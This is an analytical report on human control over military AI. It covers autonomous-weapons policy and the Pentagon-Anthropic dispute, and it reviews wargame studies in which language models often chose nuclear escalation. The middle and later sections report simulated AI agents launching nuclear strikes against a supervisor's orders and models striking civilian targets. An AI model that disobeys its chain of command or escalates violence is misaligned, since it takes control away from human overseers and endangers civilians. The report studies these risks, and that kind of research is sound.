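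Weapons that defend a ship or base against a sudden or massed attack are exempt from this review if a person supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report these waivers to Congress, with the reasons for them and their expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

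The review's practical effect is unclear. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it, which means either that none had met the criteria for review or that officials had granted waivers. When reporters asked again after the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not say which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

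The review also applies to a type of weapon, not to each attack. The officials who approve a drone may not know that a commander will later use it near the Chinese border. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. Johnson set similar limits when he drew zones around Hanoi, but here the commander sets them unless the rules of engagement reserve that decision for someone higher. This could lead to a new version of what Bouchard calls an unanticipated authorised action.

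Much depends on the word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgment in this sense does not require manual control of the weapon, and can mean a person's earlier decision about how, when, where and why to use it. A comparison of allied policies in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, shows that Britain's formula, "appropriate human oversight", is no more precise. A flexible standard makes some sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles cannot wait for a person to decide, while a drone hunting vehicles perhaps can. But it also lets a government reinterpret its policy without changing the text.

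Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, about a hurried revision and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

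Since the directive is only departmental policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this point in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the two armed services committees. The Senate committee's bill would write the existing review into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the senators were not trying to slow it down.

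### Who chooses the target

American forces used AI for intelligence and planning in their 2026 operations in Iran. As far as the public record shows, this was decision support, meaning software that finds and sorts information and proposes actions but does not order attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of the most advanced commercial models inside an autonomous weapon. The president still decided whether to fight, and people gave the orders to fire.

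Software that draws up the target list can still narrow a commander's choices, much as commanders can narrow a leader's. Johnson could question each target over a Tuesday lunch because he was shown only a dozen. If software produces lists much faster than people can check them, a leader can realistically set only general rules, such as which areas and kinds of target are forbidden.

In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the US deputy secretary of defense, designated the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, which gives the software a lasting place in the military's plans. Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

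The CSIS paper argues that Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Officials tend to apply the definition to drones and missiles, but the program that directs them may soon select the target and decide when to strike. Under the directive's wording, however, Maven is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person must approve each strike, so the wider definition would change little until that approval is no longer required.

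The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would extend the directive to the earlier stage of mission planning, partly because members worry about AI generating target lists. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Hudson Institute analyst Bryan Clark called this a "big change". It would limit the use of AI at a stage where a person still decides but may have little information beyond what the software provides.

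It is hard to tell how close other armies are to removing that person. CSIS reports that a single Ukrainian or Russian drone strike usually takes three to six people, and that Russia has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone. In the same paper, CSIS says both that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These claims conflict unless "fully autonomous" means something less than doing everything without a human.

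### Buying the system

In February 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over who decides how a buyer may use a model. The Pentagon wanted access for any lawful use. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow mass surveillance inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore disagreed mainly about who should judge when the technology was ready. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes as a blacklisting.

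Trump's June memorandum settled the question in the government's favour for later contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year.

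A supplier that can refuse certain uses of its AI has some of the power that the Atomic Energy Commission had under Truman, because the military needs the cooperation of an organisation outside its chain of command. But the commission answered to the president, while Anthropic answers to its owners. A government has good democratic grounds for refusing to let a company decide how it fights. Those grounds are strongest when elected leaders make the decision themselves, and weaker when "any lawful use" lets whoever holds the contract decide later.

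The company still has influence after its veto is removed. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, "the more the decisions that developers make ultimately drive outcomes". A defence secretary can own a model outright and still not know how it will rank targets in a crisis.

Hegseth has built an organisation to use autonomous systems on a large scale. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and roughly $54 billion was requested for it for 2027. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational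 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines for the new command, which is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command will have officers whose job is to use autonomous weapons and who will plan on having them available. Creating it does not give a machine authority to fire, and its weapons would still need approval under Directive 3000.09.

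### The decision at Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft a text and left open whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat, which reported the decision, wrote that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. In December 2024, Russia was one of three countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 voted in favour.

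For now, the decision takes no authority away from any leader. The experts will have to settle what the American directive leaves vague, including how much a person must know about a target and how late that person must be able to intervene. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to be operating more than a year before the experts finish.

### Tests of human control

Critics argue that a promise of human control means little unless somebody can test whether the human controls anything. An officer in the loop adds very little if he has ten seconds to approve each target, sees only what the software shows him and has never rejected its advice. The analyst Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that, without ways to hold people accountable, even the Senate's bill could preserve only "the appearance of human control."

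ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a minimum time for human review, so that commanders would have to justify full autonomy as an exception for a particular mission. It also recommends that companies demonstrate oversight and reliability before they win a contract, because "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed" once the military has fielded a system. For nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

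A minimum review time would be a real constraint, but it could also get people killed, because a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles may not have that much time. The exemption for supervised defensive weapons exists for this reason, and any test would probably need a similar exemption.

One reply to the critics is that a declaration has to come first. Washington and Beijing could hardly agree on how to test human control before agreeing that they wanted it, and neither is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command software. Shanahan calls the Biden-Xi statement and the informal consensus around it "opening moves" and an important beginning. Truman's order reserving the atomic bomb to himself came before both civilian custody and coded locks, which gives this view some support.

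A government can act at home without waiting for its rival to go first. The United States can time how long its own officers spend on a target, and record how often they overrule the software, without China's consent. Truman's order in 1948 would have been much weaker if the generals had already held the bombs. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

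## How AI models and human players escalate in crisis simulations

Leaders would want to know how AI behaves in a crisis before giving it any say over escalation. Researchers have tried to find out by putting language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries. The models used nuclear weapons almost every time in some games and hardly ever in others. Other researchers have run crisis games with human players, which show whether people hand authority to machines and whether they retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a pilot.

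### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports the most detailed experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They acted simultaneously and had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

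At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side carried out a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, which would destroy cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level.

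| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne's scale ranks a strategic threat above a limited nuclear strike, so a player that only threatened cities would also count as having passed the tactical level.

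Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Whenever a player made a nuclear move, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a move up to three steps higher, and only that player knew the change was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Schelling had warned of such accidents at the brink of war. Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive.

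GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it faced a deadline. Without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost to every rival. With one, it always crossed the threshold and won 75 per cent of the time. A leader who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it too cautious. The deadline games also had more alarming storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

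Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent stepped down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

### Strikes on civilian targets

Payne's work follows a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which made five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the military or foreign-policy decision-makers of their countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated early on and that most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, in which simulated agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Bouchard found deliberate disobedience extremely rare among naval officers, so a leader could not assume that a model would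 fail only in the ways officers do.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's set-up to study how models choose targets. Six countries, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions each turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models and set them in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

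Meta's LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The models averaged 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9 such strikes per simulation, respectively. These strikes were a small share of the actions in a simulation, which could number up to 252, but a single attack on a hospital or refugee camp may be enough to change the politics of a war.

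The strikes also became more harmful as the fighting continued. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths from strikes on each kind of target. For strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, the estimated average rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Civilian strikes depended heavily on the model and little on the region. A defence ministry that chooses a supplier is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how readily its software will propose such attacks.

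Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. There were also no human players, so the results can be used to rank the three models but not to show that officers would have done better.

### How much depends on the game

Payne's rules rewarded escalation too. The side that made the more escalatory move usually gained territory, which stood for overall advantage. A large enough lead won the game outright, and when a deadline arrived, whoever held more territory won. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but players faced no penalty for civilian deaths. The models could not see the numerical value of each move, but they could see territory change hands. Their briefings also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that inaction would look like weakness, and another included a statement that the nuclear taboo existed for good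 reason but that "all options must be considered".

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result when they left out the goal. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot yet tell whether escalation comes from the models, the objectives or the use of a menu of moves.

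Three research teams tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour varied widely across their studies. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 written crises and asked them whether to avoid escalation or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians.

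| Test of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one choice in a written crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: games without a deadline | Tactical threshold crossed in 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | Tactical threshold crossed in every game |
| Touchent: last move against a defenceless opponent | 93 to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both players. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one case. That is still far below Payne's 95 per cent, so the scenarios and rules probably explain much of the rest. Because the risk accumulates, a low rate per answer should not reassure a leader much if the system will make many decisions.

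Nobody in a game suffers the consequences of a nuclear war, whether the players are models or people, and League and Dawson think that games push human players towards action as well. But a real crisis would frighten people in a way that a game does not. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it. If so, games without real consequences are a poorer guide to how people would act in a crisis than to how models would.

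Companies replace their models so quickly that each result soon describes an older model, but models have remained sensitive to framing through at least one such change. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions encouraged coercion, and escalation fell sharply when the framing stressed norms. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so it is weak evidence about nuclear use.

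### Unstable answers as a reason not to delegate

A leader should not give authority to a system whose choices depend so much on the set-up, even though that dependence could also be a reason to dismiss all these results. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. On average, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. They conclude that such answers are not a sound basis for high-stakes decisions.

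Some of this variation was built into the test, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary. Those choices explain Touchent's results less easily. In a scenario where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs. In the same scenario, it launched in 93 per cent of runs with an added instruction to do all its reasoning in English, and in 37 per cent with the same instruction for Japanese. The responses in the Japanese version often included the moral consequences of a launch, which the prompt had not mentioned.

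The effect did not appear in every model. GPT-5.2 and several others launched nearly every time in any language, so a model can be consistent without being restrained. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

A government could keep its own system's prompts and settings fixed and test that exact version thoroughly, which would help with routine tasks. In a crisis, however, much of the text the system received would come from intelligence reports, allied messages and enemy statements that nobody had seen during testing.

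Human advisers are also inconsistent, and Jensen and colleagues did not ask any of them the same questions. But leaders can usually learn something about how a particular officer will use discretion. Truman's chiefs, for example, trusted Ridgway with a conditional authority to strike that they had hidden from MacArthur. A leader has little basis for judging a model this way when its test results range from under 2 per cent to 100 per cent. This inconsistency is a stronger objection to letting a model order an attack than to asking it for advice, because a leader can check its advice against other advice if there is time.

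### What human players did

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues have compared language models directly with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same players. Nuclear weapons were not an option. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. According to Drinkall, they also differed from the experts in how readily they suggested using autonomous weapons. The models are now old, but this is one of the few experiments that include a human comparison.

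RAND's game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing whether people would hand over authority to machines. Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could decide how much freedom to give them. They did give machines authority, and they changed the settings during the conflict partly to signal resolve, which resembled the commitment devices that Schwartz and Horowitz later tested on the British public. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single exploratory game about conventional war, and the researchers recommended playing more scenarios.

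Losing a drone rather than a crewed aircraft seems to make restraint easier. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security professionals play nearly identical crises in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, which was a drone for some groups and had a crew for others. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, as he explained in War on the Rocks. He also checked the finding with a survey experiment.

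On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft had no crew. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

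The aircraft in the games and the Iranian case were remotely piloted, so these examples bear on the danger civilian control can pose to aircrews, not on what happens when a machine decides to fire. Kennedy's restraint after losing a U-2 in October 1962 put more pilots at risk. A leader whose reconnaissance aircraft are uncrewed can wait for the other side's answer without risking a crew.

The same quality may make leaders more willing to send drones where they would not risk a pilot. In an earlier version of the article, Lin-Greenberg (2018) argued that drones increase how often states use force but help limit escalation once a crisis begins. RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. An opponent who expects a leader to tolerate the loss of a drone has less reason to avoid shooting it down, so a drone makes a weaker tripwire than the Berlin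 garrison did.

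## Whether civilian leaders would let AI make escalation decisions

Leaders who argued over a single tanker or bridge seem unlikely to let software decide whether to widen a war. The case for expecting them to refuse has two premises:

1. Political leaders keep for themselves the military choices whose political effects are much larger than their military size.
2. A leader who delegates such a choice to AI gives up control over its timing and content.

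If both are true, leaders will not let AI make escalation-sensitive decisions.

The first premise, that civilian leaders keep escalation decisions for themselves, fits most of the history. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose which freighter the navy would board. In the 1999 Kargil war, Vajpayee forbade Indian pilots to cross the Line of Control, which was not marked on the ground. But leaders can keep control only of decisions they recognise as escalatory. Kennedy and McNamara treated the hunt for Soviet submarines as a supporting operation and left most of it to the navy.

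Whether the second premise holds depends on what the software does. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a collection of papers on AI and the decision to go to war, distinguishes decision support from automated self-defence, in which a machine could start a conflict by itself. Under automated self-defence, a leader gives up control of the decision's timing and controls its content only through the rules he wrote beforehand. With decision support, he formally keeps control of both, so the argument gives him no reason to refuse it.

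The prediction that civilian leaders won't let AI make escalation decisions has held so far for nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller see "very little inclination anywhere" to automate the decision to use them, and several governments have promised not to.

### When there is no time to ask

Leaders have delegated even nuclear decisions when they feared that their orders would come too late. Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders delegated the decision to the reserve command post of their Perimeter system. Both governments cared about escalation, but they thought that no decision might be made if it had to come from the capital.

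The law professor Ashley Deeks thinks that states may come to see AI-automated force as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks. A government would probably call this self-defence, but Deeks argues that it may in effect delegate the decision to start a war to AI. Her abstract appears in Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*.

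Erskine and Miller describe a scenario in which autonomous underwater vehicles start a war, partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot as a signal. Human judgement is no guarantee against this mistake, since Soviet submariners did not recognise American practice charges as signals in 1962. But a frightened captain could at least talk to his officers before he fired.

In Erskine (2025), *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Deeks says senior leaders should state clearly whether anyone may delegate the use of force to a machine, and by what standard. She also advises keeping people in charge of these decisions unless the machine is more accurate, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error.

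It is therefore wrong to claim that leaders will always refuse to let AI make escalation decisions, since they may have too little time to decide themselves. But time pressure justifies less delegation than it may seem to, because leaders had hours or days to make most of the decisions in this history. Truman had a weekend to think about bombing Manchuria, and Thatcher's ministers could have met for longer than they did.

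### A subordinate without political ambitions

Some leaders might see AI as a way to tighten their control. A leader who relied on software would have less reason to fear a political challenge from a commander like MacArthur, who wrote to the leader of the opposition in Congress. Software could also send a leader's limits to every ship and aircraft at once and check each planned strike against them, which would relieve the overload that Bouchard found at the top of large operations. If software had enforced Vajpayee's order not to cross the Line of Control, Air Chief Marshal Tipnis could not have made his private exception for pilots in pursuit.

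*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats AI as compatible with both centralised and decentralised command. It expresses the hope that Western armies will use AI to empower subordinates rather than monitor them, but a leader who distrusts his generals may prefer to use it for monitoring.

The company that makes the software may still object in public, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A president can dismiss a general who objects publicly but can only stop buying from a company.

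A more serious difficulty is that the leader must write the limit before the crisis shows what it should have been. By McNamara's account, he realised what the quarantine rules allowed only when he imagined a captain applying them to a tanker full of fuel. A captain might have hesitated to fire at the tanker, but software that followed the rules exactly would not have. If every ship ran the same software, they would all make the same mistake, whereas a captain who misreads an order affects only his own ship.

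Leaders would also find it hard to improve such limits through experience. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares AI for decisions on war with codes for secret military messages. People who use a code know what they want from it, and they can discover that it has failed if the enemy acts on their messages. People who use AI to decide on war often cannot specify in advance what they want beyond good advice, and they cannot prove afterwards that the advice was bad because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

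AI models also sometimes disobey their instructions. In simulations, AI agents have launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command", according to War on the Rocks.

### Losing control without deciding to

A leader who delegates no decisions can still lose much of his control if software determines which warnings reach him, which options he sees and how quickly he must choose. Erskine and Miller fear that the few people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons could end up "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that they cannot understand or check.

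Control over the list of options matters most. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an article in the Stanford International Policy Review, argues that a system which sets the number and variety of choices can steer people towards one they would not otherwise have made, often without their noticing. In a paper that Erskine and Miller summarise, the philosopher Karina Vold counts the same function as a possible benefit, because software that narrows and ranks the options could help a tired commander. Both may be right, since a short list helps leaders who can find out what it leaves out but could steer those who can't.

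The evidence on pace comes mainly from Gaza. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites investigative reports in which anonymous Israeli sources said that AI raised the production of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. The sources also said that superiors judged the people reviewing targets by how many they produced, and one said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target.

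In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think the reports of seconds-long checks were probably wrong and that the results reflected how much confidence commanders had chosen to require before a strike. If so, people kept more control than the reports suggest, but the important decision was where to set that threshold. A prime minister might never hear about that decision, or might mistake it for a technical setting.

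American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, using AI to help rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). President Lyndon Johnson would have needed about 21 years to approve that many targets at a dozen per Tuesday lunch. Lower in the chain of command, an Australian commander may have ninety seconds to act on a recommendation that he cannot fully audit and must still answer for, according to The Cove.

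Officers may also adopt AI without the head of government knowing how they use it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, and that its effect on human decisions is "unexplored". *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the rapid spread of such tools through the American forces, partly to take over routine work. The president may later choose among three plans that all began as AI drafts, even if the staff officers who used the tools only meant to finish their work sooner, not to take a decision away from the president.

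*Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) names a related dependence of states on private systems to produce and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions.

Rivalry within governments might limit the danger. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each build their own systems and give the president conflicting assessments. They regard this as a further complication, but it could also help by showing the president that the answer was uncertain. A single merged recommendation would hide that uncertainty, and so would matching assessments from agencies that had unknowingly used the same model.

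### What officers trust AI to do

How much control leaders lose this way depends partly on whether people accept the software's advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

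| Condition | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but a similar ratio.)

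Unlike the public, the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their training may explain this. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to change their answers. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. A prime minister looking at a missile warning may be more like the public, because she cannot identify the missile herself.

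For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war, with its features varied at random, and rated their trust in it. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was also higher with some human control and with international regulation.

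The officers trusted AI most for collecting intelligence, at 0.68, about 0.07 more than for strikes. They were warier of letting AI attack than of letting it supply the information people use to decide whether to attack. This fits the idea that civilian leaders are more likely to lose control through AI advice than through formal delegation. But Lushenko's scenarios described technology for fighting a war, so they are only indirect evidence about advice on whether to escalate, and neither study tested politicians.

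Distrust of automated systems can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Ten minutes and three options

Suppose that software warns a prime minister that a neighbouring country is about to fire missiles at her air bases. She has ten minutes. Reaching her takes two, the briefing takes three and sending her order takes two, which leaves three minutes to think. The screen shows three options, ranked by how many aircraft each would probably save:

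1. Bomb the missile launchers.
2. Move the aircraft to other airfields.
3. Wait for confirmation.

She has no other source of information.

The ranking leaves out the risk that bombing the launchers will bring in the neighbour's ally, and the list doesn't include telephoning the neighbour's leader. She may not notice either omission. Amoroso and colleagues write that people tend to stay close to the first suggestion they see, and to reason as if the information in front of them were all there is. Brown, Gould and Hamilton add, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, that a system designed to maximise the chance of winning may favour escalation, and that commanders with only minutes to respond may depend on it entirely.

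She also needs to know how likely the warning is to be true. If the software detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without one, that probability depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the warning.

| Chance of an attack that day, before the warning | After the warning | If an independent source, equally accurate, confirms it | If that source detects nothing |
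|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 99.8% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the prime minister's own knowledge matters. If the neighbour's envoy made a serious offer last night, which the software may not know about, the first row may be closer to the truth and the warning is probably false. If the screen shows only "84 per cent", she cannot see that the figure depends on a political assumption she can judge better than the software can.

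AI might give a civilian leader more time to decide by detecting an attack sooner. Amoroso and colleagues object that somebody must then check the result, because even a very accurate system can make a rare and catastrophic error. If the software raises the alarm three minutes earlier than human analysts would, but checking it takes four minutes, the leader has one minute less to decide.

If she approves the first option, the design has kept a human in the loop by leaving the decision to her, but she has had little influence over what she was asked to approve or reject.

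Human advisers can put a leader in a similar position. At Chequers, Thatcher's ministers had no independent source of information, and nobody told them that the *Belgrano* had turned away. But they could ask Admiral Fieldhouse what he was unsure of, and they knew whose advice they were taking. The prime minister in the example, by contrast, may not know who decided that saving aircraft was the right measure.

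### Leaders who fear voters and leaders who fear generals

Elected leaders have to justify a war in public. Erskine and Miller warn that a government that relied on opaque software might be unable to explain its decision, or even fully understand it. Lushenko expects that leaders could lose office if they were blamed for a failed war based on a machine's recommendation. These risks give elected leaders a strong reason not to delegate escalation decisions to AI openly.

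Fear of blame may also make civilian leaders defer to the software. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides a system will be blamed personally if this goes wrong, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. The same probably applies to a prime minister, because if she ignores a warning and the missiles arrive, an inquiry will find the warning in the records. American presidents seem to have deferred to generals partly out of a similar fear.

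Software that makes escalation decisions could appeal to an autocrat who fears a coup, because it needs fewer officers, and any general he trusts to start a war might also turn troops against the capital. He also has less need than an elected leader to explain the software's decisions to the public. But he would depend on the engineers who maintain it, and he could not be sure that they had not changed it.

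The Soviet case is a reason not to overstate this temptation. Soviet leaders distrusted their armed forces enough to keep the first bombs under industry's control, yet they probably never put an automatic trigger into service. An autocrat may be more likely to use AI to monitor his generals than to let it make escalation decisions for him.

### Keeping the decision in human hands

An independent second source of advice would help the prime minister most. It would need its own sensors and analysts, who should reach a conclusion before seeing the software's ranking. In the first row of the table, such a source would raise the estimated chance of a real attack from 9 per cent to 91 per cent if it confirmed the warning, or lower it to 0.1 per cent if it contradicted it. A second team that used the same satellites or the same model would add much less. Separate sensors and analysts are expensive,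 and they must be ready before the warning comes.

Two other papers that Erskine and Miller summarise propose changes to institutions. Yee-Kuang Heng wants governments to train decision-makers and challenge groupthink, and Mitja Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body so that designated people take responsibility for decisions that involved AI. These changes could improve the option list in advance but could not do much in the final ten minutes.

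A leader's right to be asked again is more useful when the leader has approved an attack that has not yet happened. The order could expire after a set time, or forces could be required to check with the capital if an important fact changed. Under the second rule, forces would have had to tell ministers that the *Belgrano* had turned. Software is well suited to detecting that a ship has reversed course, but somebody would still have to specify beforehand that its course mattered. Checking back also requires faster communications than Thatcher had with *Conqueror*, and an expiry time must leave forces long enough to act, which some of Johnson's weekly approvals did not.

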